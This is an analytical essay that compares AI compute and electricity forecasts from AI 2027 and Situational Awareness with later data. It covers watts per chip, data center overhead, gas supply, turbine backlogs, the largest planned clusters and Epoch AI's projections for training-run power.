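AI 2027 can be checked against a single company, OpenAI, which has disclosed power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100e, or 1,090 watts each. This is below the world average, probably because most of OpenAI's computing power at that date came, by Epoch AI's account, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The watts per H100e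 aren't independent evidence of efficiency, since the researchers worked out the number of chips from the power. At about the same point in the scenario, OpenBrain has 2 GW and 2.5 million H100e. Compared with OpenAI's figures, the scenario's power was almost exactly right, but its number of chips was more than 40 percent too high.

### Where the other watts go

Less than half of the electricity in an AI data center goes to the AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the rest by starting with the chips and adding one layer of equipment at a time, using Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems:

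| Layer | Multiplier | Total for every 1,000 watts of chips | Layer's share of the facility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | – | 1,000 watts | 41% |
| Rest of the server, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips | 1.53 | 1,530 watts | 22% |
| Other computing equipment, such as network switches | 1.14 | 1,744 watts | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 2,442 watts | 29% |

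An H100 draws 700 watts by itself. With Epoch AI's multiplier, a facility would need about 1,700 watts per H100, including about 1,000 for the rest of the data center. Dean allowed 1,000 watts per H100, which left only 300 for the rest. Aschenbrenner used SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,400 watts.

If Dean's overhead was too low by the same factor for every chip, his 830 watts per H100e becomes about 1,400 watts. That correction explains nearly all of the gap if the real figure is 1,500 watts, and about half if it is 2,000.

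The multiplier of 2.5 could be wrong, because it describes a design at peak operation and some cooling systems are twice as efficient as others. According to Epoch AI's sales database, a data center draws "roughly twice" the power its chips do. With a multiplier of 2, the world total at the end of 2025 would be 24 GW.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the mix of chips. Dean modeled the world's stock on Nvidia's best products, but the stock also includes older chips and less efficient ones from other companies. China is the extreme case. It has 5 percent of the world's AI computing power but uses about 11.5 percent of the gigawatts, according to *Europe 2031*, so its chips need more than twice as many watts per H100e as the world average. The scenario's Chinese site, with 800 to 1,000 watts per H100e, would need much more power than assumed unless most of its chips came from Nvidia.

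The two counts also cover slightly different chips. Dean included chips from any maker that were at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100, and removed old ones from the count. Epoch AI includes only chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't remove old ones. It compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Dean's measure also accounts for the number of bits in each number, though this makes little difference for most chips. None of these differences is likely to explain much of a twofold gap.

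### The forecast for 2027 with more power per chip

The late-2025 figure of 1,500 to 2,000 watts per H100e is too high for Dean's 100 million H100e because newer chips need less power. AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. If the average for all chips in use improves at that rate for two years, it falls to between 770 and 1,020 watts per H100e. Dean's 100 million would then need 77 to 102 GW, compared with 150 to 200 GW at the late-2025 figure.

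Chip sales in 2026 point to a similar total. Computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the 20 million H100e of late 2025 become 52 million at the end of 2026, more than Dean's 40 million, and 135 million at the end of 2027. Dividing 2.6 by the efficiency gain of 1.4 shows that power demand would grow about 1.86 times a year, from 30 GW to about 56 GW at the end of 2026 and 104 GW at the end of 2027. The world's AI chips would therefore need 62 GW in early 2027, most of a year before Dean expected.

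This extrapolation could easily be wrong by 20 or 30 GW. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with signs of a slowdown that were not statistically significant. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, and the 2027 figure depends heavily on them. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that supply-chain bottlenecks are making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Money has not been the constraint so far. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, a level Dean forecast for 2027. The research organization RAND, in a forecast cited by the ITU, estimated that AI data centers would need 68 GW by 2027, which is much closer to Dean's total than to 100 GW.

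An increase from 56 to 104 GW in 2027 would add 48 GW, which is about 6 percent of the world's record for new nameplate capacity, 27 percent of its record for the average power of new plants, and 30 percent of its record rise in generation. If the United States' share is between 70 and 80 percent, it would have to supply 34 to 38 GW. That is about 60 percent of its nameplate record, but 1.5 to 1.7 times the average power of the plants it built in 2002 and 1.7 to 1.9 times its record rise in generation. To keep the increase within the US record for generation, the new data centers would have to average only a little over half of their maximum power.

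Official forecasts imply a much smaller increase. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expects average electricity use by all customers together to grow by 6 GW in 2026 and 15 GW in 2027. Even in Dean's original figures, American AI grows by 11 GW and 26 GW in those years. The difference is partly due to timing, since chips sold late in a year use little electricity before it ends and many wait months for installation. Chips also rarely draw their maximum power. Ostrovsky put AI at only "a few percent" of American electricity use in mid-2026, which also suggests that the actual load was below what the chips could draw. The government's forecast may be too low as well. Either way, 100 GW of AI chips would probably use considerably less electricity than a steady load of 100 GW.

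Dean's figure of 10 GW for OpenBrain, the leading company, has held up well. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to the internal forecast that Epoch AI cites. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Compute growth was "mostly on pace," with the possible exception of the largest training run, but the paper predicts that growth in training compute will slow later.

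According to *Europe 2031*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast also extended beyond the scenario, to 435 GW worldwide by 2030. To reach that from 62 GW in three years, the total would have to grow about 1.9-fold each year, adding about 208 GW in the final year. That final-year addition is 1.2 times the average output of all the power plants the world built in 2025, and 1.3 times the record annual rise in world generation. *Europe 2031* forecasts slower growth, in line with newer work by the AI Futures Project, because it expects chipmakers to run short of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It puts the total at about 370 GW in 2031. Reaching that from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 would take 60 to 70 GW of new AI capacity a year, a little over a third of the average output of the plants built in the world's record year of construction.

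## The 100-gigawatt cluster in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected one training cluster in 2030 to use more power than Dean expected all the AI in the world to need at the end of 2027. His method was also simpler. He extended a trend in the size of training clusters, whereas Dean worked out how many chips the factories could make. Aschenbrenner then argued that the electricity would come from American natural gas. AI 2027 has no comparable argument about power plants, so his forecast includes more claims to check.

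### The two tables

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about chips and power, Aschenbrenner started from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Outside analysts thought it had about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which he counted as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year, and he assumed that clusters would grow at the same rate, or about tenfold every two years.

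| Year | H100e in the largest cluster | Cost | Power | His comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

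The power column is the number of H100e times 1 kilowatt. This 1-kilowatt figure is lower than SemiAnalysis's 1.4 kilowatts for a real H100 because Aschenbrenner expected some gains in efficiency, but he used it for every year from 2022 to 2030. He thought that if chips became much more efficient than expected, developers would use just as much power and get more computation from it.

Aschenbrenner expected a dollar to buy about 35 percent more computation each year, so in his table a gigawatt of cluster costs $50 billion in 2022 ($500 million for 10 MW) but only about $10 billion in 2030. The actual price has not fallen that fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts it at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that price, a cluster that needs 100 GW, including cooling, would cost over $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy one that needs about 30 GW. In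 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that power and other infrastructure limited clusters more than willingness to spend did, but at three times the cost he expected, money could become an obstacle too.

His second table covers all AI. He expected total investment to double every year. The largest cluster would grow faster than that because it would take a rising share of the world's chips. He gave power as a percentage of US electricity production, which is about 4,250 TWh a year, or 485 GW on average. The gigawatt column converts those percentages.

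| Year | Annual investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power as share of US production | Average power (GW) | Share of TSMC's 2024 output of advanced wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 24 | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 97 | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | several hundred million | 100% | 485 | 400% |

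Aschenbrenner added in a footnote that not all of this would be in the United States. He used the American grid only as a yardstick.

It is unclear whether the percentages cover every AI chip in use or only the chips shipped that year, but the numbers fit the second reading better. At 1 kilowatt each, the 100 million H100e shipped in 2028 need 100 GW, about 20 percent of US production, and the 2024 row works out the same way. The second reading also fits more recent data, since the previous section's extrapolation from chip sales has AI adding about 26 GW in 2026, close to the 24 GW in the table. A total of 24 GW for all chips in use would be too low, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed about 30 GW.

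However, Aschenbrenner wrote about the percentages as if they were AI's whole demand. This interpretation makes the demand easier to meet, and the ratios below use it unless otherwise noted.

### Three claims against the building records

Situational Awareness projects that the largest cluster's power use will grow by 90 GW from 2028 to 2030, or 45 GW a year, and that the power used by all AI will grow by 388 GW, or 194 GW a year. The table divides these additions by the same three kinds of record as before.

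| Claim | GW a year | Records used | Ratio to nameplate record | Ratio to average power of record plants | Ratio to record rise in generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cluster, if in the United States | 45 | United States | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| All AI, anywhere | 194 | World | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All AI, anywhere | 194 | China | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| All AI, if in the United States | 194 | United States | 3.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |

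The cluster needs about twice the average power of the plants the United States built in 2002, its best year. Nearly all of those plants burned gas, and they could have supplied about 52 GW if they had run whenever they were available. Two such years in a row would therefore be enough, provided that all the new plants supplied only the cluster and ran almost constantly.

If the cluster instead grows by the same percentage each year, it adds 22 GW in 2029 and 68 GW in 2030. The 2030 addition is 3.1 times the average power of the American record plants, and 1.3 times what they could have supplied at full availability.

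For all AI, the ratio to the world's record is so close to 1 that, given the uncertainty in the estimates, it could be above or below 1. Ember's *全球电力评论2022* (2022) estimates that world demand rose by a record 1,414 TWh in 2021, while IEA's *Electricity Market Report* (2022) puts the rise at over 1,500 TWh, about half of it in China. With the IEA's figure, the last ratio in the second row is 1.1 instead of 1.2.

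A ratio near 1 would leave little or no new electricity for other customers. World demand grew by 97 GW in 2025, and AI can only have been a modest part of that. If other customers keep adding 80 GW a year, the world needs 274 GW of new average power a year, or 1.5 times what its record build-out supplies. If AI's demand grows by a constant percentage each year, AI alone adds 268 GW in 2030, which is also about 1.5 times that supply.

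Aschenbrenner didn't predict the scenario in the last row, which would require the United States to add generation equal to 80 percent of its present total in two years. But he argued that the important clusters had to be in America or closely allied democracies, because a foreign government could otherwise steal or seize the AI systems inside them. If the United States hosted 70 to 80 percent of the world's AI, as the previous section assumed, it would need six to seven times the average power of its record plants.

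These ratios are much higher if the percentages cover only one year's chips. In that case, AI would add as much as 485 GW in 2030 alone, which is 2.7 times the average output of the plants the world added in its record year and about four times the average output of those China added in its own.

### Enough gas for 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner knew that most people would consider this growth out of the question. US generation had risen by barely 5 percent in ten years, and even utilities that had started to get excited about AI had only raised their forecast for the next five years from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. His case for the 100 GW cluster has six steps:

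1. The Marcellus and Utica shale formations, around Pennsylvania, produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day.
2. That much gas could generate about 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Simpler generators would get just under 150 GW from it.
3. A new well produces about 0.01 billion cubic feet a day, so the cluster would need about 1,200 new wells.
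4. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them all in ten months.
5. Gas plants cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt, so 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion.
6. Combined-cycle plants take about two years to build.

The conversion in the second step is reasonable. It implies that a cubic foot of gas, which contains about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of heat, yields 0.167 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The plants would have to be about 55 percent efficient, as good combined-cycle plants are. Aschenbrenner used a lower yield, 0.13 kilowatt-hours, in a footnote.

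*Situational Awareness* somewhat underestimates the number of wells needed for 100 GW. If 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day can generate 250 GW, then 100 GW takes 14.4 billion. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, that is 1,440 wells, which 40 rigs would take 12 months to drill instead of ten. The paper's 1,200 wells would supply only about 83 GW. At the lower yield in its footnote, 100 GW would take about 1,850 wells and 15 months, and with simple generators it would take 2,400 wells and 20 months.

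A footnote about maintaining production contains a bigger mistake. Aschenbrenner wrote that a well produces about 20 billion cubic feet of gas in its lifetime, so two new wells a month, which one rig could drill, would replace what the cluster burns. But the cluster would burn 14.4 billion cubic feet a day, or about 440 billion a month, and replacing that takes 22 new wells a month. He may have calculated this for the 10 GW cluster, where two wells a month is right. The 100 GW cluster would need seven or eight rigs permanently, and probably more at first, because a shale well's output drops quickly after it opens.

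None of this weakens his argument much. The Marcellus had about 80 rigs in 2019 and 40 when he wrote, so drillers could find 40 more, and they could spare eight to maintain production. US shale output was roughly 70 billion cubic feet a day in 2020, and the cluster would need about a fifth of that. Adding this gas over two years means growth of about 10 percent a year from the 2020 level. By his account, US gas production more than doubled in a decade, which takes 7 percent a year. The cluster would therefore require somewhat faster growth, but the gap is far smaller than the multiples in the table above. Pipelines could take longer to build than wells, and he did not discuss them.

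### Not enough turbines

Aschenbrenner called the plants "the harder part" but gave them only a few lines. Their cost has risen a great deal since then.

Combined-cycle plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost $1,116 to $1,427 per kilowatt, according to GridLab (2025), a nonprofit that advises on electricity planning. His figure was a bit low even for these projects, which were already under way. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that the average cost rose from under $1,500 in 2023 to $2,157 in 2025 (EnergyNow, 2026). IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026), which argues against building them, gives at least $2,500 for the newest proposals, generally excluding financing and pipelines.

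A Utility Dive article on EPRI research reports that the average price rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. The article calls these turbine prices, but they can only be prices for whole plants. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts that turbines alone will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 price.

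At $2,157 to $3,000 per kilowatt, 100 GW of plants costs $216 billion to $300 billion, two to three times Aschenbrenner's estimate. The 9.2 GW gas plant that SB Energy plans at Portsmouth has a budget of $33 billion, or about $3,600 per kilowatt. If plants are available 92 percent of the time, developers would also need about 109 GW of them to supply 100 GW reliably.

A buyer who can spend trillions of dollars on a cluster can probably also pay extra to get gas turbines sooner. Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said that its customers pay more for faster delivery and currently care more about speed than efficiency, and that prices were especially strong for data center projects (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026).

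The trouble is that money doesn't buy a turbine quickly. Two years may still be a fair estimate for construction, but developers now have to wait for the main component:

- GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*.
- Siemens Energy had lead times of three years or more in August 2026, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.
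- Wood Mackenzie gives lead times of six years.

GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025) found that new combined-cycle plants often couldn't start before 2030 or 2031. Marshall's *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says* (2026) cites a BloombergNEF analysis showing that the time needed to bring a gas plant online grew by 23 percent between 2023 and 2025. A developer who ordered turbines in December 2026 would get them between late 2029 and 2032. Few plants ordered now could be running by the end of 2030, unless another buyer gave up its place in the queue.

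The queue for gas turbines is long because manufacturers can make only 60 to 70 GW of them a year worldwide, Wood Mackenzie estimates. In the summer of 2026, the three largest manufacturers had about 220 GW waiting, more than three years of the world's output. GE Vernova had 116 GW, Siemens Energy had 69 GW and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of large turbines, according to Jaffe (2026). In one quarter, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed agreements for another 20 GW.

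One American cluster growing by 45 GW a year would take between two thirds and three quarters of the world's turbine production. The share could be closer to half if the production figures leave out steam turbines, which supply about a third of a combined-cycle plant's power. Adding 194 GW a year for all AI would take about three times what the factories can make.

Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year in the coming years, up from its earlier estimate of 90 to 100 GW. It attributes 70 to 80 GW of that to ordinary demand, such as countries replacing coal with gas. That leaves 30 to 50 GW a year for data centers and other AI-related customers worldwide, and Aschenbrenner's cluster would need nearly all of it.

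GE Vernova is spending more than $160 million to raise its output from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026. The first stage of the Portsmouth project could need 24 to 30 of these turbines. At the same output per turbine, 100 GW would need at least 260 turbines, more than three years of GE Vernova's production after the expansion.

Only a handful of suppliers can make the single-crystal metal blades used in the hottest part of a turbine, so building more factories does not fully solve the supply problem. Wood Mackenzie considers these blades the industry's critical bottleneck and also mentions a shortage of specialized workers. EPRI's Bobby Noble told Utility Dive that restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would probably also affect the price and supply of parts.

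This weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the barriers to building in the United States are "entirely self-made," by which he meant climate commitments, permits, environmental reviews and utility regulation. Relaxing those rules might well get pipelines and transmission lines built sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for a turbine.

Past construction supports the forecast in Situational Awareness more than the order books do. American developers have exceeded the 45 GW a year the forecast requires at least once, when they added 57 GW of gas capacity in 2002. For 2026, they planned to add only 6.3 GW, about half of it combined-cycle, according to the EIA. Wood Mackenzie expects them to add 63 GW from 2026 to 2030, or about 13 GW a year. After the earlier boom, demand for turbines collapsed and left manufacturers with factories they didn't need, which may make them cautious about expanding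 now.

Aschenbrenner thought generators would be faster to install than combined-cycle plants. Generators need more gas for the same power, but gas is easier to get than power plants, as the drilling figures show. He described solar panels and batteries as not "totally crazy" but rougher than gas. At an American capacity factor of 25 percent, 45 GW of average power takes 180 GW of panels a year, almost six times the country's record of 30.8 GW from 2024. The cluster would also need batteries to run at night. Nuclear power is too slow, since he expected a large reactor to take a decade.

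### The largest data centers so far

Two and a half years after publication, the 2026 row of the cluster table looks very accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site in November 2026, Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.04 GW of IT power. Colossus 2 had 0.95 GW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.82 GW. With cooling, New Carlisle can draw about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so even a fairly large error would leave the site near Aschenbrenner's 1 GW.

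*Situational Awareness* was also right about the number of chips in the largest cluster. Its table has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 1 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest site in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000, and expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million in July 2026. In late 2025, the newsletter AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* found that none of the essays' trendline predictions looked particularly wrong, which is still true for the size of the largest cluster.

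For 2028, he seems to have expected too much. These are the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, ranked by their IT power once finished:

| Data center | IT power when finished (GW) | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1.93 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1.75 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1.63 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.53 | 2027 |

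The biggest site has less than a quarter of the 10 GW in Aschenbrenner's table. The gap in computing capacity is a little smaller. Epoch AI's highest figure for a planned site is 3.7 million H100 equivalents, for Meta Hyperion at the start of 2028, compared with Aschenbrenner's 10 million.

This list could still grow. Epoch AI includes a planned site only when construction has started and the developer has a good chance of finishing it. The largest projects go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a company could break ground in early 2027 and have a bigger site by the end of 2028. To match the table, it would have to build more than four times as much as anyone is known to be building at one site. It would also need power, and the wait for a new gas turbine is now longer than the time it takes to build a data center.

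Another way to estimate the size of future sites is to extend past growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continues from 1.04 GW, the record will double 2.5 times in the 25 months to the end of 2028 and 4.9 times in the 49 months to the end of 2030. Aschenbrenner's figures include cooling and other overhead, so the table adds 20 to 40 percent for these, the range Epoch AI normally uses.

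| Date | Aschenbrenner's cluster (GW) | IT power if the record doubles every ten months (GW) | The same with cooling (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 | 1 | 1.04 (measured) | about 1.2 |
| End of 2028 | 10 | 5.9 | 7–8 |
| End of 2030 | 100 | 31 | 37–43 |

The table's 2028 row is slightly above this trend, and its 2030 row is more than twice the trend's value. The trend is an uncertain guide to 2030, because it covers less than three doublings and the table extends it by almost five more. Known plans are already below it. If Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest site in the spring of 2028, the record will have taken about 16 months to double. The trend's 31 GW for 2030 is also far above the 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expect for the largest training run that year, though a company does not have to use a whole data center for one run.

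Aschenbrenner's power figures grow faster than the measured trend because he held the watts per H100-equivalent constant. In his table, both the number of chips and the power double about every seven months. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has also doubled every seven months, but the record for power has doubled every ten. The difference implies that efficiency improved by about 40 percent a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate for AI hardware.

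One kilowatt per H100e was about right for 2026. Colossus 2 has 0.95 GW for 1.1 million H100e, or about 860 watts each before cooling. Meta Hyperion has 1.63 GW for 3.7 million H100e, or about 440 watts each, if both figures describe the finished site. At 440 watts each, the 10 million H100e in the 2028 row would need 4.4 GW of IT power, or 5 to 6 GW with cooling.

Two more years of 40 percent gains would lower the power per H100e to about 225 watts, and 100 million H100e would then need 27 to 31 GW with cooling. A single site would reach 100 million H100e in 2030 if capacity kept doubling every seven months. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about the cluster's computation but overestimate its electricity use by a factor of three. By his own reasoning, however, developers who could get 100 GW would use it to run several hundred million H100e.

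### Linking several sites

Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that a key uncertainty was whether a cluster would need all its power in one location. He wrote that spreading it over 100 locations would be a lot easier. Each location would then need 1 GW, slightly less than New Carlisle can already draw.

Linking data centers could close most of the gap to the 10 GW cluster. The five largest planned sites have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power, or 11 to 13 GW with cooling, but they serve rival companies. However, Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States will together exceed 9 GW by 2029. If OpenAI could train one model across all of them, and was willing to stop serving customers with those chips during training, it would have something close to Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster about a year late. Epoch AI thinks developers will probably expand single data centers to several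 gigawatts before they try training over long distances.

A 100 GW cluster would take about 37 sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Spreading the cluster across many regional grids would let developers use spare capacity in each, and no single utility would have to serve a load larger than most countries'. The chips would still need the same 100 GW and the same number of turbines, so the cluster's record ratio would remain about 2 as long as all the sites were in the United States.

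The comparison changes if some of the sites are abroad. The cluster's growth of 45 GW a year is a quarter of the average power supplied by the plants the whole world added in its record year. The plants China added in 2025 could supply a year of that growth with less than half their output. Aschenbrenner would have accepted sites in close democratic allies, but not in China or the Gulf states that were offering power to AI companies when he wrote. The largest additions of capacity have not been in those allied countries. The European Union added a record of nearly 85 GW of renewables in 2025, which would supply roughly 15 GW on average if most of it is solar.

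## Projections from Epoch AI and from energy analysts

Aschenbrenner reached 100 GW partly by assuming that AI chips would need as much electricity per calculation in 2030 as in 2022. Epoch AI and EPRI expected chips to keep getting more efficient, and their forecast for the largest training run of 2030 is 4 to 16 GW. With Aschenbrenner's assumption, the middle of their range would be about 52 GW instead of 9 GW.

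### How Epoch AI and EPRI arrived at 4 to 16 gigawatts

A training run needs more power if it involves more calculations, and less if the chips are more efficient or the run lasts longer. (A longer run spreads the work over more days, so fewer chips can do it.) The researchers wrote this as a relation between yearly growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

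In the past, training compute (the total number of calculations in a run) grew by a factor of about 4 a year, while efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 and duration by 1.26. With these figures, the formula gives annual power growth of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27, close to the factor of about 2.2 a year observed for the largest runs from 2018 to 2025.

For the years to 2030, they used these rates:

- Training compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
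- Efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The 33 percent is the average of two past trends, 26 percent for a broad set of graphics chips and 40 percent for nine widely used AI chips. The 52 percent adds a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
- Duration grows by 10 to 20 percent a year. It used to grow by 26 percent for notable models and around 50 percent for the largest ones.

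They expected duration to grow more slowly because many large runs already last about 100 days and companies are in a hurry to release new models. Runs also have a limit of about 14 or 15 months, because beyond that a competitor could start later with better hardware and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. At 15 percent growth a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. This slowdown is the main reason the forecast is higher than the historical trend.

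The researchers then combined random values of the three rates. The median result was growth of 2.6 times a year, and 80 percent of the results were between 2.2 and 2.9. Starting from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, five years of growth leads to 4 GW at the lower of those two rates and 16 GW at the higher.

The table varies one rate at a time and holds the other two in the middle of their ranges. Setting all three to the middle gives about 9 GW.

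| Rate | Value that lowers power | Power in 2030 (GW) | Value that raises power | Power in 2030 (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in training compute | 3.6 times | 4 | 4.9 times | 19 |
| Improvement in efficiency | 52% | 6 | 33% | 13 |
| Growth in duration | 20% | 7 | 10% | 11 |

Compute has the largest effect, but the forecast can reach 16 GW without unusual growth in compute. It does so if compute keeps growing 4.2 times a year while efficiency improves by 33 percent and duration by 10 percent. The forecast is 4 GW if power keeps growing 2.2 times a year, as it has since 2018.

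The researchers acknowledged that the three rates may affect each other. A company that can't lengthen its training runs any further might settle for less compute instead of building a bigger cluster, which would make the low end more likely.

The projection also depends on its starting point of 80 MW, which comes from a trend line through many models. xAI's cluster for training Grok 3 already had a peak power of about 150 MW, and starting from that figure, the same growth rates lead to 8 to 31 GW. The original range is also correct only if "2030" means the beginning of the year. By the end of 2030, it would be 9 to 48 GW, with an upper end about half of Aschenbrenner's figure. But the researchers considered it unclear whether even a 10 GW training run was feasible by 2030.

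Others made similar forecasts in 2025. RAND expected training to need up to 1 GW at a single site by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Anthropic predicted that the largest runs would need 5 GW across several sites as early as 2027. Epoch AI and EPRI expected only 1 to 2 GW by 2028.

So far, data center construction is ahead of the Epoch AI forecast. The forecast's fastest growth rate implies a training run drawing about 0.6 GW in November 2026. The New Carlisle site could already draw twice that, though not necessarily for a single run.

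In the last year before 2030, the power demand of the largest training run would grow by 2 to 11 GW. Even 11 GW is only half the combined average output of the power plants the United States built in 2002.

### Total AI power in the United States

A single training run uses a small part of the AI industry's power. According to Epoch AI, AI companies divide their power about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Several companies also train large models at the same time. If single runs reach several gigawatts, the whole industry will need at least tens of gigawatts.

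To estimate the total, the researchers assumed that AI had 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. They then tried several growth rates:

| Basis for the growth rate | Rate per year | World in 2030 (GW) | United States in 2030 (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installed computing power, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 | 60 |
| Fast expansion of AI chip production | 70% | 140 | 70 |
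| Cloud companies' spending, growing as in 2025 | 40% | 100 | 50 |
| Cloud companies' spending, as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% | 60 | 30 |

In the two spending rows, the percentage is the growth in yearly investment, so total power grows faster than that rate. Even if spending stayed almost flat, the world would add 10 to 13 GW of AI capacity a year.

They concluded from these estimates that AI could need more than 50 GW in the United States by 2030. That would take about 18 GW of new power in the final year, or 0.8 times the average power of the record American plants. In the 70 percent row, the final year adds 29 GW, or 1.3 times that average.

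The half share for the United States is low compared with some of the evidence they cited. In one dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had 75 percent of the computing performance. With that share of the same world totals, American AI power would be 45 to 105 GW in 2030.

The 10 GW baseline has proved less accurate than the growth rates, since the chips sold by the end of 2025 already need about 30 GW. The researchers considered 100 GW plausible for 2030, but if chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, demand will pass that level about two years earlier.

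### A 2024 study, a supercomputer and a national project

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing 4 times a year until 2030, or whether power, chips or data would run out first. According to its later summary, the study found that this growth was possible and that the largest training run would then need over 5 GW. The study also included an aggressive scenario in which American data centers of all kinds grew from 40 to 90 GW by 2030. BloombergNEF's main forecast for that year is now 118 GW, which is 28 GW above the aggressive scenario.

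In April 2025, Epoch AI researchers projected that if the trend in AI supercomputers continued, the largest one in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The power requirement of the largest supercomputers had been growing by a factor of 1.95 a year. The Colossus site in Memphis had about 0.3 GW in May 2025, and doubling that every year for five years would give 9.6 GW.

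The record for a single site has since grown faster than that, doubling about every ten months. Extending this newer trend to June 2030 gives about 20 GW of IT power, but the largest sites now under construction fit the older trend better, so 9 GW still looks like a reasonable guess. The largest campus that Epoch AI's dataset listed for 2030 is in Abu Dhabi and has a planned capacity of 5 GW.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered what would happen if the US government pooled the country's AI chips, without predicting that it would. They started with the roughly $99 billion of AI hardware already in the country and extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, which adds about $230 billion of hardware a year. This gives the project 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The yearly spending is close to $244 billion, which is the same share of GDP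 as the Apollo program at its peak. They estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW of power and thought chips would be a tighter limit than electricity. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of additional gas plants for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders ahead of everyone else's, a considerable advantage in the current market for gas turbines.

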